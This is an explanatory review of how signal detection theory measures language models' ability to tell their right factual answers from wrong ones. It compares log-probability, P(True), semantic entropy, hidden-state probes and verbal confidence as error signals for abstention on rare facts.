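# Signal Detection Analysis of Language Model Self-Monitoring on Rare Knowledge

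## Self-monitoring, abstention and signal detection theory

Many people put factual questions to chatbots built on language models, which are computer programs that predict text, and some of the answers are wrong. A model has some capacity for self-monitoring if a number taken from it, such as the probability it gave its own words, tends to be higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. A number meant to do this is called an *error signal*. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, provides a way to measure how well an error signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The measurement matters most for rare knowledge, meaning facts that seldom appear in the model's training text, because a model is most likely to be wrong about those facts.

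### How a language model comes to state a falsehood

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice the unit is the token, which may be a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

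p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly across tokens as it increases. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A model asked for the capital of Australia might put 0.95 on "Canberra" and most of the rest on "Sydney". The probability of a multi-token answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a long answer looks improbable merely because it is long. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore averages the log probabilities of the tokens and uses the average as the model's evidence for its answer.

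Nothing in this loop looks up a verified fact. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning, the model learns from fluent text that isn't labelled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If the model has learned nothing useful about a person's date of birth, some date will still have the highest probability, and the program will print it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

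Researchers call a plausible but false statement of this kind a hallucination. The word also covers answers that contradict the user's prompt, such as a miscount of the letters in a word in it. The birthday error is a *factual* hallucination, meaning one that conflicts with the outside world. Closed-book question answering tests for factual hallucinations. The model has no search tool, and a grader can mark each answer right or wrong.

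### Declining to answer

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. It ranges from a plain "I don't know" to partial forms, where the model disclaims knowledge but still guesses. The survey's grounds for abstaining include ambiguous questions and harmful requests, but for factual questions the relevant ground is that the model is probably wrong. A false date stated as confidently as a true one gives the reader no reason to check it, while a refusal at least prompts the reader to look elsewhere. A safe system should decline once the chance of error is high enough, and how high depends on how much harm an error would do.

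Language models differ widely in how often they abstain when they cannot know the answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented species names and explicitly allowed them to reply "NA". About a third of the 11,399 replies still classified the non-existent species, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%.

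Refusing is always the right response to a question about an invented species, but refusing a real question may forfeit a correct answer. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. Among the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% and o4-mini on 24%. Counting only right answers still ranks o4-mini higher, and Kalai and colleagues argue that such scoring teaches models to guess, because a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and a blank has none.

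The percentages do not explain this large improvement. The newer model might have a better error signal, or it might equally have a signal of the same quality and a stricter rule for when to answer. Signal detection theory is designed to distinguish these two explanations.

### Two distributions and a threshold

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the idea to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 was working on psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations. Someone who repeatedly compares a 20-gram weight with an 18-gram one will occasionally report that the lighter one feels heavier. Fechner proposed that noise in the nervous system makes the sensation vary from trial to trial, so on those trials the person is not guessing, and the lighter weight really does feel heavier. The frequency of these errors can therefore be used to measure how far apart the two average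 sensations are relative to the noise. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the same reasoning to tasks in which an observer answers yes or no to one item at a time.

The signal detection model has two bell curves on a single axis, which represents strength of evidence. One curve shows how often each strength occurs when the thing to be detected is present (the signal), and the other shows how often it occurs when the thing is absent (the noise). The signal curve lies further to the right, but the curves overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The observer picks a threshold and says "yes" to everything above it. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of signal trials above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of noise trials above it.

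Two numbers then describe the observer. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two curves, and the *criterion* is the position of the threshold. If both curves are normal distributions with the same spread (real ones often have unequal spreads), then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the curves coincide. A *c* of zero puts the threshold midway between them, a negative *c* is lenient and a positive *c* is strict.

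Wixted shows how accuracy can mislead when sensitivity is not separated from response bias. Two people study a set of faces and later have to pick them out from new ones. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% and wrongly accepts 50%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, so their memory is equally good, but the second says "old" more readily, with a *c* of −1 against the first person's 0. Averaged over old and new faces, the first scores 84% correct and the second 74%, which makes the second person's memory look worse.

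### One hundred answers

For a language model, one curve describes its right answers and the other its wrong answers, and the evidence is the error signal. Suppose a model drafts answers to 100 questions, 60 right and 40 wrong, and a developer sets the system to decline when the signal falls below a threshold.

| | Signal above threshold: answer given | Signal below threshold: system declines | Total |
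|---|---|---|---|
| Draft answer right | 45 (hits) | 15 (misses) | 60 |
| Draft answer wrong | 12 (false alarms) | 28 (correct rejections) | 40 |

The hit rate is 45/60 = 0.75 and the false-alarm rate is 12/40 = 0.30, with z-scores of 0.67 and −0.52. Using unrounded z-scores, d′ is 1.20 and c is about −0.08. The signal therefore separates right from wrong answers moderately well, and the threshold is almost exactly midway between the signal's means for the two groups. The system shows the user 57 answers, 79% of which are right, and withholds 15 right answers. If it never declined, the user would see all 100 answers, 60% of which are right.

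The developer can move the threshold without touching the model:

| Threshold | Right answers given (of 60) | Wrong answers given (of 40) | H | F | d′ | c | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 53 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.19 | −0.60 | 73% |
| Middle | 45 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.20 | −0.08 | 79% |
| Strict | 28 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.68 | 88% |

Each row is one point on a graph of *H* against *F*. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) is the curve through the points for all thresholds, from one that lets nothing pass to one that lets everything pass. Changing the threshold moves the system along this curve, and the curve itself moves only if the error signal gets better or worse.

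The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes the whole curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher signal than a randomly drawn wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In the example it is about 0.80, which is realistic. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results and finds that AUROC on factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85.

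The differences within that range matter in practice. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured four small open-weight models on trivia questions and found AUROC values from 0.76 to 0.85. Keeping only the half of each model's answers with the strongest signal raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base, which had the highest AUROC, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2-9B, which had the lowest. Llama's lower starting accuracy left it more room to improve, but that does not explain the whole difference, because Llama also achieved about 55% of the gain that a perfect signal would have brought, compared with about 47% for Gemma.

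### Judging the world and judging one's own answer

The face test and the 100 answers use the same arithmetic, but the judgments are about different things. In the face test, the observer judges a fact about the world, whether a face was on the list. Psychologists call this a type 1 judgment. If the experimenter then asks how sure the observer is, the observer makes a type 2 judgment, which is about their own performance. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) sets out the type 2 version of the two-by-two table, in which a hit is high confidence in a correct response and a false alarm is high confidence in an incorrect one.

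Self-monitoring in a language model is a type 2 task, in which the model judges whether its own answer is likely to be right. "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" is a question about the world, but the abstention threshold applies to the model's judgment of its answer. The evidence for that judgment can be the model's response to a further question instead of an internal probability. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) pairs each direct question with a second one about the model's own answer. The hit rate is then the share of correct answers for which the model responds "yes" to the second question.

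Moving from type 1 to type 2 analysis loses some rigour. Fleming and Lau warn that the simple d′ assumes two normal curves of equal spread, and that if the type 1 evidence meets this assumption, the type 2 evidence derived from it cannot. The area under the type 2 ROC (AUROC) avoids that problem because it makes no assumption about the shape of the curves, but it still varies with how well the person does the task itself. Fleming and Lau prefer meta-d′, the type 1 sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. As Cacioli points out, meta-d′ is defined for a choice between two alternatives, which a free-form factual question does not offer. For the same reason, the warning about d′ does not carry over directly. Still, d′ is best kept for explaining the idea and for rough work, with the AUROC as a check.

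### Why calibration is a different property

Much of the literature on confidence in language models reports calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and average accuracy. For example, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Calibration alone is not enough for an abstention policy.

In the simplest counterexample, from Yona and colleagues, a model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But on the 100 questions above, it is equally confident in its 60 right answers and its 40 wrong ones, so a threshold can only accept all of them or none. Its ROC curve is the diagonal line of chance performance, with an area of 0.5 under it. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to tell individual right answers from wrong ones, which is the same as type 2 sensitivity.

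A model can also be poorly calibrated but separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. Cacioli imagines a model that reports 95% confidence whenever it is right and 60% whenever it is wrong, with an overall accuracy of 80%. It is overconfident on average, and the usual calibration score (the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy) ranks it below a model that reports 90% every time and is right 90% of the time. But any threshold between 60% and 95% would remove all its errors and keep all its right answers, so its AUROC is 1. A developer can repair poor calibration by relabelling the confidence scale, and the AUROC does not change as long as the relabelling keeps the answers in the same order. Relabelling cannot help the model that always reports 60% separate right answers from wrong ones, because all its answers would still have the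 same confidence.

Real models lie between these extremes, and even a well-calibrated model can have to discard many correct answers to reduce its errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to discard about 28%.

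### What rarity might change

Kalai and colleagues give good reason to expect more errors on rare facts. They derive a rough lower bound for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. This bound concerns the error rate, which is separate from how well a signal distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones.

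The worked example shows how easily a drop in the accuracy of the answers given can be mistaken for a drop in self-monitoring. If the hit rate stays at 0.75 and the false-alarm rate at 0.30, but the questions cover rarer facts and the model gets only 20 of 100 right, the system gives 15 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Only 38% of the answers the user sees are correct, down from 79%. To the user, self-monitoring seems to have become much worse, but d′ is unchanged. The only change is in base accuracy, which is the share of questions the model would get right if it answered them all.

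Rarity could also lower the error signal for both right and wrong answers. If both curves shifted left by half a standard deviation and the threshold stayed fixed, the hit rate would drop to 0.57 and the false-alarm rate to 0.15. The separation between the curves would again stay the same. The threshold would be too strict for rare facts, with *c* rising from −0.08 to 0.42, and a developer could correct this by setting a lower threshold for them.

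A real loss of sensitivity would be more serious, because no choice of threshold can make up for it. Research on people gives some reason to expect one. Fleming and Lau note that the same person tends to show better type 2 sensitivity on an easy task than on a hard one. In the extreme case, someone guessing blindly between two options is right only by chance, and introspection cannot identify which guesses are correct. It is less clear that this applies to free-form questions. A blind guess at a birthday is almost never right, so a model's few correct answers about obscure people may rest on something it learned, and the model may still be able to tell them from its wrong answers.

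The curves might also change shape. If right answers are spread more widely or more narrowly on rare facts than on common ones, a signal could work under a lenient threshold and fail under a strict one. Finding that models make more mistakes about obscure facts, or that their refusals protect users less well there, therefore does not show whether the distributions of right and wrong answers have moved closer together, shifted relative to the threshold, or changed shape.

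## The signals tested and how answers are scored

To draw the two distributions for a real model, a researcher needs an error signal and a right-or-wrong mark for every answer. A poorly chosen signal can miss information the model has, and marking errors can raise or lower the measured sensitivity. Researchers take error signals from five main sources: the probabilities of the words in the answer, the model's verdict on its finished answer, the variation among its answers when the same question is repeated, its internal activity, and its written confidence rating.

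### Length-normalised log-probability

The cheapest signal comes free with the answer. The program already has a probability for each token it picked, and the signal is the average of the logarithms:

signal = (1/L) Σ log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1})

*L* is the number of tokens in the answer, and each term is the log probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. Dividing by *L* removes the automatic penalty for length. If a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a four-token answer has each of those probabilities twice, the product is 0.54 for the first and 0.29 for the second, but the average log probability is −0.31 for both.

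Averaging also has a drawback, because it can make a model that gives wordy answers look more confident than one that gives short answers. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only the last word is uncertain. If that word has a probability of 0.5 and the five before it have probabilities close to 1, the average log probability is −0.12, the same as for a one-word answer with a probability of 0.89.

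The signal also depends on wording. A model asked who was US president in 1962 may split its probability among "JFK", "John F. Kennedy" and "President Kennedy", so each version gets a low probability even though all three are correct. Cacioli therefore treats the signal as a measure of fluency, which only partly overlaps with correctness. When Cacioli sorted the answers of four models into quarters by this signal, accuracy rose from each quarter to the next for every model on both sets of questions. Some companies do not release token probabilities, so outside researchers cannot compute the signal for their models.

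### The model's own probability that its answer is true

A second prompt can show the model its question and answer and ask whether the answer is correct. The program reads the scores *z* for the tokens "Yes" and "No" before any reply appears. The formula, which *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) takes from a 2022 method of Kadavath and colleagues, is

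P(True) = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)] = 1 / [1 + exp(z_No − z_Yes)]

The second form holds at a temperature of 1. If "Yes" scores 2 points above "No", P(True) is 0.88. Unlike the answer's log-probability, P(True) does not depend directly on the answer's length or the number of ways to phrase it.

The main weakness of asking models to check their own answers is that they tend to endorse them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a yes-or-no check on its answers to questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short reference answers. The model endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. That gives a d′ of 1.67, which is useful sensitivity, and a *c* of −1.34, which is a very lenient criterion. A developer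 who accepted every "yes" would let about two-thirds of the errors through. P(True) keeps the underlying probability, so the developer can require 0.9 or 0.99 instead of the 0.5 at which "yes" overtakes "no".

A stricter threshold does not help when the model has a strong false belief, because the same belief produces both the answer and the "yes".

### Semantic entropy over repeated samples

Another approach is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy counts agreement in meaning, so differences of wording do not matter. The program samples perhaps ten answers at a temperature above zero. A second model then checks pairs of answers, and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. The entropy of the clusters is

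SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the samples, or of their probability, in cluster *c*. If seven of ten answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the entropy is 0.80 with natural logarithms. If all ten mean Canberra, it is zero. High entropy suggests an error, so the error signal is the entropy with its sign reversed.

The method requires ten answers and many comparisons per question. Self-consistency, a simpler related method, skips the clustering. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* drew three samples and calculated the share that agreed with the model's answer at temperature zero.

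Both methods measure whether the model would give the same answer again, but a model can repeat an error every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many such cases in Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. A large group of its TriviaQA answers had almost zero entropy and included both right and wrong answers. Entropy cannot rank the answers in this group because they all have the same value.

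### A linear probe on hidden states

For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers, called a hidden state, and the next layer works from that list. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one of these lists. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, write it as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* holds one weight for each number in it, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Their probe estimates the chance that a token belongs to a fabricated entity, such as an invented name, date or citation. A probe for the correctness of a whole answer can have the same form. The researcher finds *w* and *b* by training on answers already marked right or wrong. This is the only one of the five signals that needs marked answers before anyone can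 compute it.

A trained classifier may not be necessary. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced the hidden states to a few dimensions, averaged those of right and wrong answers separately, and scored each new answer by which average it was closer to. This rule came within 0.02 of the trained probe's AUROC across nine models, and on the small model GPT-2 it needed only 25 labeled examples to reach 90% of its full AUROC. The two groups differed mainly in their averages and much less in their spread, which resembles the simplest model in signal detection theory.

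A probe's accuracy also depends on which tokens it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, got their best results from the tokens that contain the answer, such as the name or the date. Phillips and colleagues instead read the hidden state of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Their probe can therefore only predict whether the model will answer correctly, without access to the answer itself.

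Probes often fail on unfamiliar material. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes generalised only between tasks that call for similar skills. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on three others, the average AUROC for each of eight models fell to between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several sets at once raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models with at least a billion parameters. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hidden states of some errors largely overlap with those of correct answers, so even a well-trained probe may be unable to detect those errors.

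### A verbal rating

Any user can ask a model how sure it is of an answer. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty") after each answer. The tasks were multiple-choice knowledge questions, mathematical word problems and a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions.

The ratings clustered on round numbers. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

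Clustering in the ratings limits an abstention policy more than it limits the AUROC, which still ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across the six models. No threshold on Gemini's rating can select its most reliable 50% of answers, because 68.4% of its answers tie at the top rating. Clustering also leaves the ROC with a few widely spaced points, whereas a log-probability would give a nearly continuous curve.

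Changing the scale helped a little. Every model scored better on Dai and Wang's main measure with a scale of 0 to 20 than with 0 to 100, although that measure has a problem discussed at the end of this section. When the scale started at 60, the ratings still bunched near the top, which suggests that they depend partly on the models' habits in choosing numbers and not only on any estimate of the chance of error.

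Verbal ratings can rank right answers above wrong ones nearly as well as log-probabilities do. On TriviaQA, Kumaran and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.74 for Gemma's ratings and 0.76 for its log-probabilities. The two measures may still carry different information. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Miao and Ungar found that the direction in a model's hidden states that predicts accuracy is almost at right angles to the direction behind its verbal confidence. Moving a hidden state along one direction would barely change its position along the other.

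### Where probes win and where they tie

Probes need labeled answers and access to the model's internals, so they are worth using only if they separate right answers from wrong ones better than output-based signals do. On TriviaQA, whether they do depends on the model. The table compares each team's linear probe with the strongest output-based signal that team tested, using AUROC values from Phillips and colleagues and two from Obeso and colleagues.

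| Study | Model | Output-based signal | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 (semantic entropy) | 0.81 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Ministral 8B | 0.82 (semantic entropy) | 0.75 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 (semantic entropy) | 0.75 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 0.84 (semantic entropy) | 0.89 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 (token entropy) | 0.92 |
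| Obeso and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 (token entropy) | 0.95 |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token. It works very well for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and much less well for the 70-billion-parameter one, while the probe works slightly better on the larger model. Two models are too few to show that size is the cause. The probe's advantage is also more consistent on long answers, where the probe scores 0.85 and 0.87 for the two Llamas and no output-based signal scores above 0.76.

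The probe performed better on Qwen3 4B, the model with the large group of zero-entropy errors. Within that group, the probe's scores still varied between answers, and it rated many of the wrong ones as risky. Phillips and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the two signals across the four models they studied (0.34 to 0.54). A simple formula that combined the signals usually did better than either alone.

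The gap between the probes and the other signals is widest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to trap models with popular misconceptions, which they often repeat with confidence. In Cho and colleagues' tests of four models on it, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94, while P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy reached 0.44 to 0.64. The advantage disappeared on three ordinary question sets. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the distance to the two averages scored 0.91 to 0.97. In all these tests, the researchers supplied the answers and recorded how the model processed them. The results show that probes can use hidden states to distinguish true answers from false ones, but a model's own errors may be harder to detect than errors that someone else wrote.

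Two studies from autumn 2026 give reasons to doubt some of the probes' success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictors that used only features of the prompt, including the question's broad difficulty category. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these predictors over all items and 2.5 points worse on obscure items, though both differences are within the variation between test splits. Much of what a probe learns is probably which questions are hard.

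A signal that only detects whether a question is obscure will have a respectable AUROC on a mixture of famous and obscure facts, because most errors fall on the obscure ones. Among obscure questions alone, where a user most needs the signal, it will perform at chance.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested a simpler classifier that used ten features of the visible answer text, and it matched or beat the hidden-state probes when models wrote their own answers. The study also found that automatic scoring by rough rules can create a false probe signal, which persists even when the probe is tested on other data, the usual check. For example, if a rule tends to mark long answers wrong, a probe could score well by detecting length.

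The same study does contain evidence that some information stays hidden. In one task, an ant follows directions on a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. Wrong positions are chosen so that the proposed position alone gives no clue to whether it is correct. On short paths, where the model could do part of the computation, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the output-based score. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe had almost no advantage, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.54.

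Rankings also depend on the measure. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), probes matched or beat output-based signals on two scores that reward calibration. Recalibrating every signal generally put the output-based ones ahead on one score, the expected calibration error, but a linear probe still led on the other. Recalibration that keeps answers in the same order does not change the AUROC, so a developer can infer little from this reversal about which signal would catch more errors.

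Figures from separate publications are even harder to compare. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) lists TriviaQA results from earlier work, including 0.83 for a semantic-entropy method, whereas Obeso and colleagues measured 0.91 for semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B. That difference is larger than most differences between methods.

### The design of Cacioli's two studies

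Most of the comparisons above use only the AUROC. Cacioli's two 2026 studies also estimate the criterion or the shape of the distributions, using length-normalised log-probability as the signal. They are *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, released in March, and *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, whose corrected version is dated 30 July.

The March study used three models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base. An "instruct" model has had further training to follow instructions, and a "base" model has only been pretrained. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at each of seven temperatures (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0), for a total of 168,000 trials. Natural Questions, which has short factual answers, served as a check on the TriviaQA results. The July study added Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under the same protocol, which brought the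 total to 224,000 trials. Cacioli had registered the hypotheses and analyses in advance only for the original three models.

Both studies use the same answers from the three original models. A result that appears in March and again in July has therefore held up under a new analysis, but it is not an independent replication. All four models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran in a compressed format on a single consumer graphics card. They are small by 2026 standards, and neither study shows whether the results hold for the largest models.

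To draw an ROC from a continuous signal, Cacioli divided it into bins and treated every boundary between bins as a threshold. The March study used 20 bins of equal width. The July study used eight bins, with boundaries set so that each bin held an equal share of the answers at temperature 1.0. Both studies kept their boundaries fixed across temperatures.

The choice of bins strongly affected one model, Mistral. At low temperatures, almost all of its answers fell into a few of the equal-width bins. The study measured sensitivity with d_a, a variant of d′ that allows the two distributions to have different spreads. Mistral's d_a was between 1.68 and 2.15 with equal-width bins and between 1.45 and 1.59 with equal-count bins, while the AUROC hardly changed.

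Cacioli also gave the three March models 2,000 four-option TriviaQA questions. The two instruct models chose correctly 97.5% and 94.5% of the time, and the base model 80.4%. The test was meant to check the sensitivity estimates against a second method, but the scores were too close to perfect for that. They do show that recognising a right answer among three wrong ones is much easier than producing it.

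### The forced-decoding test

The March study uses forced decoding to directly test how much log-probability measures truth and how much it measures fluency. In forced decoding, a program feeds the model a fixed answer one token at a time and records the probability the model assigns to each token. Because the model does not generate the answer, a researcher can score any answer this way.

Cacioli scored the correct answer to each question, using the accepted version to which the model assigned the highest probability, and compared it with the model's own wrong answer. In most conditions the wrong answer had the higher score, and d_a was about zero. When Cacioli replaced the models' own errors with randomly drawn wrong answers, the same correct answers scored clearly higher, with a d_a between 1.7 and 3.4.

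Cacioli concludes that the models have a genuine signal for truth, but that the fluency of their own errors masks it. The first half of the test supports this conclusion less than it seems to. A model writes what it finds probable, so its errors are wrong answers that it rated highly. If it had rated the correct answer much higher than the wrong one, it would usually have given the correct answer, and the question would not be in the comparison. The model also rates the correct answer lower because it is in someone else's phrasing.

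The second half has the opposite weakness, because a random wrong answer may not fit the question. A model can reject "1847" as the name of a composer without knowing who the composer was. Kumaran and colleagues measured this effect when they asked Gemma to check wrong answers it had not written. Its d′ was 5.08 for unrelated answers and 2.57 for plausible ones, compared with 1.67 for its own answers. Sensitivity therefore depends on which wrong answers go into the comparison. The comparison that matters for abstention uses the model's own errors, and it is also the hardest. The main analyses in both of Cacioli's studies use it, comparing right answers to some questions with the model's wrong answers to others.

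### The scoring correction of July 2026

Marking 224,000 answers by hand is impractical, so Cacioli wrote an automatic scorer. It accepted an answer that exactly matched a listed correct answer or was at least 85% similar to one as a string of characters. This rule fails when the correct answer sits inside a longer sentence. If the list has "Canberra", the reply "The capital city of Australia is Canberra" does not match exactly and is too long to count as similar.

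A human check of 1,200 answers in the March study had already shown that the scorer missed 30.1% of the correct ones, though it seldom accepted a wrong one. Cacioli argued at the time that the misses affected all conditions equally, so they would make sensitivity look lower than it was without changing any comparison.

The July correction overturned that argument. The scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's when checked against 1,200 human judgments, because some models write much longer answers than others. Cacioli added a rule that accepts an answer if it contains any listed version of the correct answer as an unbroken sequence of words. The rule raised agreement with the human markers from 0.76 to 0.86 but also produced 1.4% false positives. Cacioli recomputed every analysis in the July study, but the March study's figures still use the old scoring.

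| Model (TriviaQA, temperature 1.0) | Accuracy, old marks | Accuracy, corrected | AUROC, old marks | AUROC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.831 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.747 | 0.760 |

The AUROC columns show that the scorer's misses were not harmless, because they biased the results in different directions for different models. If a scorer fails correct answers at random, sensitivity looks lower. The example in the previous section had 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, with a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30. If the scorer wrongly fails a random third of the right answers, 15 of those 20 answers lie above the threshold. The hit rate stays at 0.75, but the false-alarm rate rises to 27/60 = 0.45, and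 d′ drops from 1.20 to 0.80 with no change in the model. The three models other than Mistral show a slight effect in this direction. Mistral's AUROC had instead been 0.06 too high. That can happen when the correct answers that the scorer misses tend to have weak signals, because moving them to the "wrong" group makes the two groups look further apart.

The main finding overturned by the correction, reported in earlier versions of the July study, was that less accurate models had more informative signals. On the old marks, the four models' rankings on accuracy and informativeness were exactly reversed, a rank correlation of −1.00. After the correction, Mistral fell from first to third in informativeness, and the correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and vanished on Natural Questions. Even −0.80 means little for four models, since a third of all possible orderings would give a correlation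 at least that strong in either direction. Cacioli withdrew the claim. The correction also overturned some smaller findings, including one that every model's signal was most informative on arts and literature.

Several results still hold. The signal's distributions for right and wrong answers have unequal spreads in some models, and the models rank in the same order by zROC slope on both question sets. The signal is least informative on science and technology for all four models, a more uniform result than before. Raising the temperature still lowers accuracy but barely changes how informative the signal is, except in Llama-3-8B-Base. Models with more informative signals still gain more accuracy by abstaining. That correlation rose from 0.80 to 1.00, but with only four models, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

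The corrected marks still contain errors. In a further check, human markers reviewed 630 answers from seven models without knowing which model had written each one. Of the answers the new scorer still rejected, 18.4% were correct, and this error rate was 2.4 times as high for the worst-affected model as for the least affected. Small differences between models, such as the 0.014 between the two Llamas' AUROC values, are therefore unreliable.

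Scoring error could also distort a comparison between common and rare facts. In the March check, incomplete lists of accepted answers caused 57% of the misses, more than long replies did. If those lists are shorter for obscure people and places, a scorer will mark more correct answers about them as wrong. The model's error signal would then seem weaker for rare facts even if it were not.

### Why meta-d′ does not fit open-ended questions

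Psychologists often divide meta-d′, the sensitivity implied by a person's confidence ratings, by d′, the person's sensitivity in the task. This ratio, called the M-ratio, is meant to remove the advantage of having better evidence. A ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence uses all the information behind the decision, and a ratio of 0.6 means that it leaves out much of that information.

An open-ended question offers no choice between two alternatives, so it provides no d′ for the denominator of the ratio meta-d′/d′. A researcher can compute the ratio anyway by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives. But then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, and their ratio stays near 1 whatever the model does. The remaining variation reflects the unequal spreads of the two distributions. When Cacioli computed the ratio this way, it ranked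 the results almost exactly as the zROC slope did, with a correlation of 0.95.

The M-ratio can also be unstable. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions in two number formats, one more compressed than the other. Of four subject areas, arts and literature had the lowest M-ratio in the more compressed format (0.61) and the highest in the other (1.54). The AUROC ranked the four areas identically in both formats. The study predates the scoring correction, but the scorer is unlikely to explain such a large reversal because the questions were the same in both formats.

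The same objection applies to Dai and Wang's case for the 0-to-20 scale. They define the task's d′ as the difference between the confidence given to right and to wrong answers, so their numerator and denominator also come from one table. Their ranking of the scales depends on that measure, although the clustering of ratings does not. The ranking would be more convincing if it were based on the AUROC.

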